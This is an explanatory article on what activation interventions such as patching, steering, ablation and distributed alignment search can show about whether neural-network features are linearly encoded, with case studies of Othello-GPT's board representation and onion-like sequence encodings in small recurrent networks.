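# What activation interventions can establish when model features may not be linearly encoded

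## How activation interventions work and what "linear" means

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

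Researchers can record all of these numbers exactly, but working out what they represent is hard. When a model continues "The keys" with "are" and not "is", something in its activations presumably marks the noun as plural. A feature is any such property of the input, or intermediate result of the computation, that the network represents in its activations. To look for a feature, a researcher can train a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers use interventions, in which they change an activation partway through the computation, let the rest of the network run as usual, and observe the output.

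To change one feature without changing the others, researchers have to decide which part of the activation represents it. They usually assume that each feature lies along a direction in activation space, or in a flat subspace of it (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent). This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has often worked well but has some known exceptions. An intervention based on it can give a convincing result even when the feature has some other shape. Which conclusions still hold without the assumption depends on what the intervention does and on which of several meanings of "linear" is intended.

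### Patching, steering and ablation

Suppose a network's activation holds two numbers. For "The key" it is h = (1, 2), and for "The keys" it is (6, 2). The later layers add the two numbers and output "are" if the sum exceeds 5 and "is" otherwise. The sums are 3 and 8, so the network gets both right.

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, replaces all or part of an activation on one input with its value from another input, the source. If the researcher swaps the entire activation (whole-state patching), the formula is simply

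h′ = h_source

In the toy network (1, 2) becomes (6, 2), the sum rises to 8, and "The key" now continues with "are".

Steering moves the activation towards a chosen value, usually by adding a multiple of some vector v:

h′ = h + αv

If v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and α = 5, then (1, 2) becomes (4, 6), the sum is 10, and the output is again "are".

Ablation removes something and looks for the behaviour that disappears with it. A researcher can set a whole component to zero or to its average value, or can delete only the part of the activation that lies along v:

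h′ = h − (v · h)v

The dot product v · h measures how far h extends along v. For "The keys", it is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2. Subtracting 5.2v changes (6, 2) to (2.88, −2.16), so the sum drops to 0.72 and the network wrongly outputs "is".

So adding v makes a singular noun plural, and removing v makes a plural noun singular. A probe along v also separates the two prompts, giving 2.2 for "The key" and 5.2 for "The keys". Reporting v as the network's plural direction would still be a mistake, because the two activations differ only in their first number. The second number is 2 for both prompts and carries no information about plurality, yet it is v's larger component and accounts for 4 of the 7 points that steering added to the sum. This is a simple case of a dormant pathway, a part of the network that does nothing on natural inputs but affects the output once an intervention activates it. The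 steered vector (4, 6) is also an off-distribution activation, since neither prompt produces it.

Whole-state patching avoids this problem because (6, 2) is an activation the network really computes. But a successful patch shows only that something at the site matters, not what it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the standard method, which uses a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted input that doesn't. The experimenter copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and checks whether the behaviour returns. The text warns that the clean value may not fit the corrupted context and that several redundant circuits may do the same job, and it recommends adding ablations, new prompts and control patches of unrelated activations.

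Patching one place at a time has a further blind spot, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out exactly for simple cases. Consider two attention heads (the components that move information between token positions), with head A feeding head B. Let a and b summarise their outputs as single numbers, with normal values a₀ and b₀, and let B respond to A along a straight line, b = ma + c. Now take any theory of how the output depends on a and b, and add to it the term

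λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first bracket is zero if the researcher patches only B, because a stays at a₀, and the other bracket is zero if the researcher patches only A, because b recomputes along its line. Patching one head at a time therefore can't detect the extra term, however large λ is, although the term could matter a great deal when both heads change together. If the candidate theories are polynomials up to degree three, single-site patching misses 30.0% of that class's dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five.

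Real networks are messier, and in 185 runs on GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI language model) and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues never found exact blindness, only weak evidence. In 171 of those runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching. They also measured one such interaction directly in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, where the downstream head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat that result as exploratory, but it suggests that the problem, though possible in principle, has little effect in practice, at least in that circuit.

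### Testing for a whole algorithm

Researchers often want to say that a network carries out a particular procedure, not just that a site matters. Causal abstraction makes this claim testable. Under it, a network implements a simpler algorithm if matching interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this intervention with a task about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then checks whether those two results agree. On the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair matches. Copying only the value "second pair matches" from the source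 run into the base run flips the algorithm's answer to True. If the network works the same way, some part of its activation should hold that value, and copying that part across should flip the network's answer too. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source. The paper includes a hand-built network that agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

In the hand-built network, separate neurons hold the separate values. Trained networks are rarely organized this way, and a variable may be spread over many neurons. An alignment map is an invertible function A that re-expresses the activation so that the algorithm's variables can still be swapped one at a time. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) writes it as z = A(h), where h is the activation and z has one block of coordinates for each variable and one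 more block for everything the algorithm leaves out.

1. Run the algorithm on a base and a source input, copy one variable from source to base, and note the output it now predicts.
2. Run the network on the same two inputs and convert both activations with A.
3. Replace the variable's block in the base activation with the block from the source, and convert back with the inverse of A.
4. Let the network finish, and check its output against the prediction.

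Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the network and the algorithm agree. If 930 of 1,000 patched runs match, the IIA is 0.93. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of these interventions.

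Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the usual way to find A. It restricts A to rotations, so that each variable's block is a flat subspace of the original activations. Let R be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 spanning that subspace. The patch is then

h′ = h + R Rᵀ(h_source − h)

Read from right to left, the formula takes the difference between the two activations, uses Rᵀ to measure how much of it lies inside the subspace, uses R to turn that measurement back into a full-length vector, and adds the result to h. The part of h outside the subspace doesn't change. In the toy network with R = (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (5, 0), of which 3 units lie along R, so (1, 2) becomes (2.8, 4.4). The sum is 7.2 and the output is "are". Gradient descent adjusts R until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The researcher originally had to set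 the subspace's dimension in advance, but a later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it as well.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports the method's first results, with perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables: whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. The two subspaces had rather different internal structures despite these perfect scores. Further analysis showed that the entailment subspace broke down into representations of the individual words, but the equality subspace did not.

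A high IIA score shows that some flat subspace can produce the predicted behaviour when a researcher patches it, but not that the network keeps the variable there, partly because DAS trains R on the same outcome that IIA scores. Much of the test's reliability comes from restricting A to rotations. With no limit on A, even an untrained network can appear to implement an algorithm.

### Four things "linear" can mean

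In the strictest sense of "linear", a feature's value is given by the activation's component along a single vector v. Steering vectors and one-dimensional ablations rely on this assumption.

A looser definition of "linear" allows a feature to occupy a flat subspace of several dimensions. For example, some language models place the days of the week around a circle. The circle does not fit on one direction, but it lies in a plane, so DAS with a two-column R could swap all of it. The network uses only a curved set of points within this flat subspace, so an intervention can produce an activation that is in the plane but off the circle, and that activation may not correspond to any day.

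Another meaning of "linear" concerns how features combine, regardless of how many dimensions they have. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that earlier definitions had treated two claims as one: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah cares mostly about the second claim, which has two parts. The first is that features combine by adding their vectors, so feedback in an informal style is the "feedback" vector plus the "informal" vector. The second is that a feature's intensity is the length of its vector, so a vague hint of Monday gives a short Monday vector. A circle representing the days of the week can satisfy both parts if each point on it becomes a ray from the origin, with the angle giving the day and the length giving how strongly the day is present. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to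 multidimensional features, but that a failure of adding and scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

A feature z has linear readout if some vector b recovers its value from the activation h, up to a small error: b · h ≈ z. A linear probe tests for this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the vector for reading a feature can differ from the vector for writing it. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector. Likewise, (0, 1.25) reads "happy" perfectly. But a perfect probe can still be a poor steering vector, because adding the cat probe (1, −0.75) to an activation raises the cat reading by about 1.56 and also lowers the happy reading by about 0.94.

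Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on the length to which the vector is scaled. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Neither result should be possible if scaling a vector always changed only the intensity of its effect and adding vectors always combined their effects.

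One objection is that gradient descent built these vectors for the purpose, and natural inputs may never produce anything like them. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and the directions found by sparse autoencoders are not obviously more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. That is a fair challenge for steering, where people add whatever vector works, but the objection still largely holds for claims about what the network encodes on ordinary text. The experiments show that later layers process some directions in a highly non-linear way, but not that the network stores its own features that way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

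### How much of the evidence is for "some" and how much for "all"

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form is that networks represent some of their features as linear directions, and the strong form is that they represent all of them that way. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. One of his reasons was that a network can play legal chess moves without containing any feature for "knights move like this". Its circuits and heuristics may only behave as though the rule held. There would then be no stored value for an intervention to patch, linear or nonlinear.

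The case for linearity is still serious. Its oldest part is arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that a model learns for individual words. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". How well this works varies a lot. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

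Linear probes on modern language models recover the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, the sentiment of film reviews and the political leaning of a text. Steering adds causal evidence. Researchers have pushed models towards positive sentiment or away from toxic language by adding a vector, and turning up one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made it write about the Golden Gate Bridge. That feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had already used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. But a sparse autoencoder can only return directions. It will cover a curved feature with several of them, so its success is little evidence for or against the presence of a curve.

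There are also theoretical reasons to expect linearity. If a layer stores a feature along a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step. According to proofs that Lee and colleagues review, training to predict the next token also pushes towards linear structure, because the model's final operation compares the last activation with a vector for each possible token. But those proofs cover only the last layer. Experiments find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and the non-linear representations in the survey appeared most often in the last layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch. A partial clue is that relations between words, such as country and capital, tend to become linear only when the two words often occur together in the training data.

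Another worry is that a layer may not have room to give each concept its own direction, since models seem to represent far more concepts than a layer has neurons. The proposed answer is superposition. A space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so a network can give each feature its own direction with only slight interference. Garg and colleagues bound the number of neurons needed when there are m features, of which at most k are active on any one input. If later layers may decode the features in any way, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough, by a classical result. If every feature must have a linear readout, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough, and the new lower bound is nearly as high, on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k).

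The sufficient number of neurons comes from bounding the interference between features. Each other active feature disturbs the readout for a given feature in proportion to the overlap between its writing vector and the given feature's reading vector. If each overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can disturb the readout by at most ε, and suitably scaled random vectors keep the overlaps that small. The lower bound is harder to prove. With too few neurons, some reading vector must overlap noticeably with many writing vectors at once, and their interference adds up.

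Linear readout therefore requires more neurons. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features roughly doubles the neurons needed with unrestricted readout and nearly quadruples them with linear readout. But the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so lack of capacity is not a reason to reject linear storage. The result does not establish whether trained networks store features this way.

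Nearly all of this evidence supports only the weak form. Finding many linear features does not show that the next one will be linear. Lee and colleagues currently count eleven studies with supporting examples, six with counterexamples and one that examines when linearity holds. The counterexamples include circles for days and months, spirals for numbers and onion-like layers for token position in a recurrent network. The strong form is false if it means that every feature lies on one direction, but the weekday circle does not refute it if it means that every feature lies in some flat subspace and has a linear readout. The same survey lists more than thirty papers that assume the hypothesis to justify a method, about twice as many as set out to test it.

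In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had also given up too early on single neurons, the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward blocks. Researchers had mostly abandoned them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates, as a working hypothesis, that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

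*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, across 23 models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Clean neurons would therefore give interventions a set of directions that the network itself writes, with no training required to find them. Some features could still have more than one dimension, because a dozen clean neurons, each covering its own stretch of a curve, can together write a curved feature. Features may also still be compressed in the residual stream, where the neurons' outputs are added together and most patching and steering takes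 place. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there but not in the neurons.

### What an intervention might be evidence for

People use interventions to support four claims of increasing strength. The first is that the information is present in the activation. The second is that changing that information changes the output. The third is that the model itself uses the information on ordinary inputs, without a researcher intervening. The fourth is that the model encodes the information in a particular form, such as along a given direction or in a given plane. In the toy network, the vector (0.6, 0.8) supports the first two claims but would mislead anyone who inferred the other two from it.

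*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Its running example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that is an association, and it shows that refusal can be decoded there. An intervention sets the activation h to a chosen value h̃ and tests whether the refusal rate changes, so that p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) differs from the ordinary rate. The "do" means that the value is imposed rather than observed. If the rate changes, the result shows that intervening at this place affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. Counterfactual questions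 concern a single case, such as which change in the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single run of a network, since anyone can repeat the run with one activation changed, but it is fair for the claims people usually want to make. A patch that restores a behaviour shows that the patched component is sufficient to shift the output. Calling the component "the mechanism" also implies that the behaviour needs it and that no other route could produce the behaviour, and a successful patch establishes neither. Similarly, steering identifies a way to change behaviour, but the intervention may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model does not normally take.

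Interpretability papers often make one kind of claim on evidence for another. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They scored verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" by their usual causal meaning, so the figure reflects loose wording at least as much as mistaken findings. The wording still matters, because "encodes" can lead readers from evidence that changing an activation changes the output to a conclusion about how the model represents the feature.

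Claims about form depend on identifiability, that is, whether the evidence rules out other encodings that would have given the same results, so they do not correspond to any one rung. When a concept occupies several dimensions, a linear probe may return the most predictive direction, and a probe trained on other data may return a different one that is also partly right. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming a linear representation should at least name the model, layer, feature and data, and specify whether the claim concerns how the representation is formed or how later layers use it. They add that a study that never tries a non-linear alternative cannot rule one out. This applies to DAS as much as to probes, because a search over rotations returns the best linear subspace it can find whether or not the network's encoding is linear.

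## Othello board states: a nonlinear encoding that turned out to be linear

The method used to study an encoding can make it look linear or nonlinear. The best-known case of a successful nonlinear method making an encoding look nonlinear is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022).

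In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc may flip many times in a game.

Othello-GPT's only input is the list of squares played so far, and its training data includes no description of the board, the rules or the disc colours. It has eight layers with 512-dimensional activations and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still 0.02%.

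### Nonlinear probes and edits

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got between 20.4% and 23.1% of squares wrong, depending on the layer, which is little better than the 26.7% to 28.9% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at layer 7. On the untrained network, their error never fell below 25.4%, so the probes weren't simply computing the board from traces of the moves.

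They then used the nonlinear probe to edit the board. Let x be the activation at the latest move, and let B′ be the current board with one disc's colour changed. The loss L measures how far the probe's output is from B′. The edit leaves the probe alone and changes the activation by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier layers and can restore the original disc. The edit therefore started at layer 4 and was repeated at every later layer. If B′ has N legal moves, the test takes the network's N most probable moves and counts the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

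After the edit, the average was 0.12 errors on 1,000 test cases with boards that legal play can reach, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 cases with boards that legal play cannot reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This was reasonable at the time because linear probes had failed and the nonlinear probe had found something that controlled the output.

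### The same board with different labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a clue to a simpler encoding in neuron 1393 of layer 5. The neuron seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the current player's.

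Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then classified the squares almost perfectly. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same in a network they had trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares classified correctly.

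| Layer | Black/white, linear (Li and colleagues) | Black/white, nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | Mine/yours, linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Mine/yours, linear (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
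| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a linear probe beats the nonlinear black/white probe at every layer. Hazineh and colleagues also tried linear black/white probes on their own network, and the probes' accuracy stayed at about 75% across layers.

Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer, without gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.723 with no edit. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" vector left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

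To see where the network uses the board, Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probe accuracy there was near its highest. The board was also linearly readable in a network with only one layer, but editing it did not change the predicted moves in the expected way. This is not very surprising, because only the final output step comes after that layer and can use the edited board.

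### Why no direction gives the colour

Consider one occupied square. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. These two values determine the disc's colour:

| Disc | Player to move | (m, t) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine | black | (1, 1) | black |
| yours | white | (−1, −1) | black |
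| mine | white | (1, −1) | white |
| yours | black | (−1, 1) | white |

The disc is black when m and t agree and white when they differ, which is an exclusive-or relation. If black counts as 1 and white as −1, the colour is c = mt.

Suppose the activation stores m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe for colour computes a score w₁m + w₂t + b, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases have scores w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b, and the two white cases have scores w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b. Each pair adds up to 2b, which would have to be positive for the black pair and negative for the white pair. So no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, even though m and t are each linearly encoded.

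A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to distinguish black discs from white ones. The sum max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suggested that Li and colleagues' probe had learned a similar combination. Linear probes trained separately on odd and even moves supported this. Each was nearly perfect, and their black-versus-white directions were nearly opposite. A single linear probe trained on all moves has to average the two directions.

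The linear black/white probes still classified more than 70% of squares correctly, partly because empty squares are easy to recognise. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the probes with a predictor that labels each disc by the player who placed it and ignores flips. This predictor classifies 80% of squares correctly and the linear black/white probe 74%, so that probe gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the mine/yours labels, the no-flip predictor gets 81% and the linear probe 99%.

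### What the edits did and did not establish

The gradient edits worked because the player to move is fixed in each position. When black is about to move, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours", so the same legal moves follow. A successful edit is therefore equally consistent with describing discs as black or white and with describing them as "mine" or "yours".

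The formula c = mt also shows why the nonlinear probe gave usable gradients. The slope of c with respect to m is t, so the gradient points one way along the m direction when black is to move and the opposite way when white is. The nonlinear probe was supplying the right sign for each position, which a researcher who knows whose turn it is can supply by hand. (The gradient also has a component along t, so this kind of edit could disturb the network's record of whose turn it is.)

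The 2022 experiment correctly showed that the network contains board information and that changing this information changes the predicted moves, but it was a mistake to infer the form of the encoding from these results. The black/white result still stands, as Nanda and colleagues accept. In the same Othello-GPT activations, colour is encoded nonlinearly and ownership linearly. "Linear" describes how an encoding relates to a particular variable, so a claim that a network represents something nonlinearly should specify the variable.

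The linear edit alone can't establish the form of the encoding either, since 0.10 errors is barely different from 0.12. Making several edits at once provides better evidence. If the representations of squares combine by addition, adding several vectors should change several squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* and found near-zero errors for combined edits. This supports additivity, though the result describes well-tuned edits, since they tried every combination of ten strengths for each test case.

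Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg's main finding is that a linear encoding can have further structure. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. They rebuilt nearly the same directions from one vector per square and one vector per label, plus a shared map to the activations. This factored probe kept 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters, while a generic compression to about the same size reached only 85%. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belonged to squares that touch that square on the board. They do not claim that the network builds the board this way, and accurate edits can't show that it does, because edits made with either the plain or the factored probe are accurate.

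### When relabelling explains nothing

If changing the labels can turn a nonlinear encoding into a linear one, perhaps any counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis can be explained away by relabeling. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this worry with a hypothetical network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

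That is too large a concession, although a researcher can make the hypothesis empty. Suppose a researcher picks a random direction v and labels an input "type A" if its activation has a positive component along v and "type B" otherwise. A linear probe for type A will be perfect in every network, trained or not, because the activations define the label. The same thing happens more subtly if a researcher tries many labels and reports only the one that a linear probe can predict, or changes the label from case to case so that the probe succeeds.

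The mine/yours labels differ in that they can be worked out from the list of moves without looking at any activation. One rule covers all 64 squares and every game, and it could have failed. The rule also makes sense for the task, because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the other player moves. It also led to predictions beyond the probe it was meant to repair. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which is what a network tracking ownership would need. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that earlier studies of chess-playing language models found the same pattern, with linear probes succeeding for mine/yours and failing for white/black.

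According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both the 2022 and 2023 papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

A relabelling is a substantive claim if it is defined independently of the activations and makes falsifiable predictions about other edits, components or networks. Even a good relabelling doesn't change how the network encodes the original variable. Someone who wants to remove colour from the network still has to deal with the exclusive-or encoding, which linear erasure can miss. There is also no guarantee that a suitable variable exists, and the onion-like encodings in some recurrent networks are a harder case.

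### What the neurons add

Probes and edits both use directions a researcher has chosen. The network's own neurons are a more independent check, since they show which variables later layers respond to. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the board, the last move and the discs just flipped. Each tree applied at most four tests in a row, such as whether D1 is "yours". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

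Many neurons follow short rules about ownership, which fits the relabelling well. But the trees received only mine/yours/empty labels, so the experiment did not compare those labels with black and white. Neuron 1393 allows a more direct comparison, because its rule needs two versions when stated by colour and only one when stated by ownership.

Singh and colleagues also tested the rules by ablation. For a given square, they switched off the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. They then compared positions where that pattern applied with controls where the move was legal for another reason. Excluding the 12 squares around the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the controls. A drop this large was about ten times as common in the targeted cases, but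 more than 90% of them did not show it. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting these moves.

Some of those other ways may not use the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than a completely correct board. Editing the board late in the game still works, giving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. So the board can control the output even in positions where the network may not normally need the full board.

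Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They deleted each square's probe directions from the layer 5 activations and trained new linear probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the level of random guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a nonlinear one, since they trained only linear probes.

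Most evidence that the board is linearly encoded comes from networks trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, where even nonlinear probes got at least 9.4% of squares wrong. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite later work showing that a championship-trained model can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the random-game model can separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of rule violation. They leave open whether editing along those directions would make the network break the rules.

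## Sequence memory in small recurrent networks: an encoding that no linear subspace isolates

Othello-GPT's board encoding proved linear under better labels, but relabelling does not always reveal a linear encoding. Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained small networks to repeat lists of symbols in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). Some of these networks encode a symbol's position in the list by the size of its vector, so no linear subspace encodes only the symbol at one position.

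The networks are recurrent, so they read one token at a time and carry all information forward in a single vector, the hidden state. In the repeat task, a network reads one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and then has to output the same tokens in the same order. At the marker, the hidden state is the network's only record of the list, so Csordás and colleagues intervened there. While answering, the network receives each token it has just output as its next input.

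The networks use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the hidden state h by

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here u_t is new content that the network computes from the current token and the old state, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and z_t is a gate whose entries are between 0 and 1. Where the gate is 0.1, the updated state is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the value in u_t.

### Looking for a subspace

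Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the list has its own linear subspace. They searched for these subspaces with a version of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated coordinate to at most one position, so the subspaces can differ in size.

Suppose the target output is K M P R. The base list is X M Y R, with random tokens at positions 1 and 3, and the source list is K U P W, with random tokens at positions 2 and 4. If the subspaces are right, copying the ones for positions 1 and 3 from source to base makes the network output K M P R.

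This worked only in the largest networks, so they next tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would suit a network with feedback, which could find the pair that begins with the token it has just output and then output the second token. Lists with repeated tokens would need another mechanism. To change one token in this test, they replaced both pairs that contain it.

The table gives the percentage of successful interventions, averaged over five networks of each size. The last column is for a nonlinear edit, which tests the paper's third hypothesis.

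| Size of hidden state | Lists repeated correctly | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The paper's introduction lists networks of size 128 among those with a linear subspace for each position, but the results support this only for sizes 512 and 1,024. Networks of size 256 have subspaces for pairs, and those of size 128 are a mixed case. Neither linear hypothesis explains anything at sizes 48 and 64.

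A failed search could just mean that DAS works badly on small networks. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs without feedback, which receive only a blank token while answering. At size 64, these also solved the task, and the pair interventions succeeded 95% of the time. So DAS can find subspaces in a network that small when they exist.

### Storing position as size

The gates' behavior suggested another explanation. In a network of size 1,024, different parts of the hidden state stop accepting input at different times, so each part stores particular tokens. In a network of size 64, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token is stored at a smaller magnitude than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove one token, like a layer, to read the next.

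Take three tokens with vectors A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and let the three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The list B A C becomes

h = 1·B + 0.1·A + 0.01·C = (0.1, 1, 0.01)

The largest entry belongs to B, so the network outputs B. This output is fed back, and the network subtracts 1·B, which leaves (0.1, 0, 0.01). A's entry is now the largest, so the network outputs A. Subtracting 0.1·A leaves (0, 0, 0.01), and the network outputs C.

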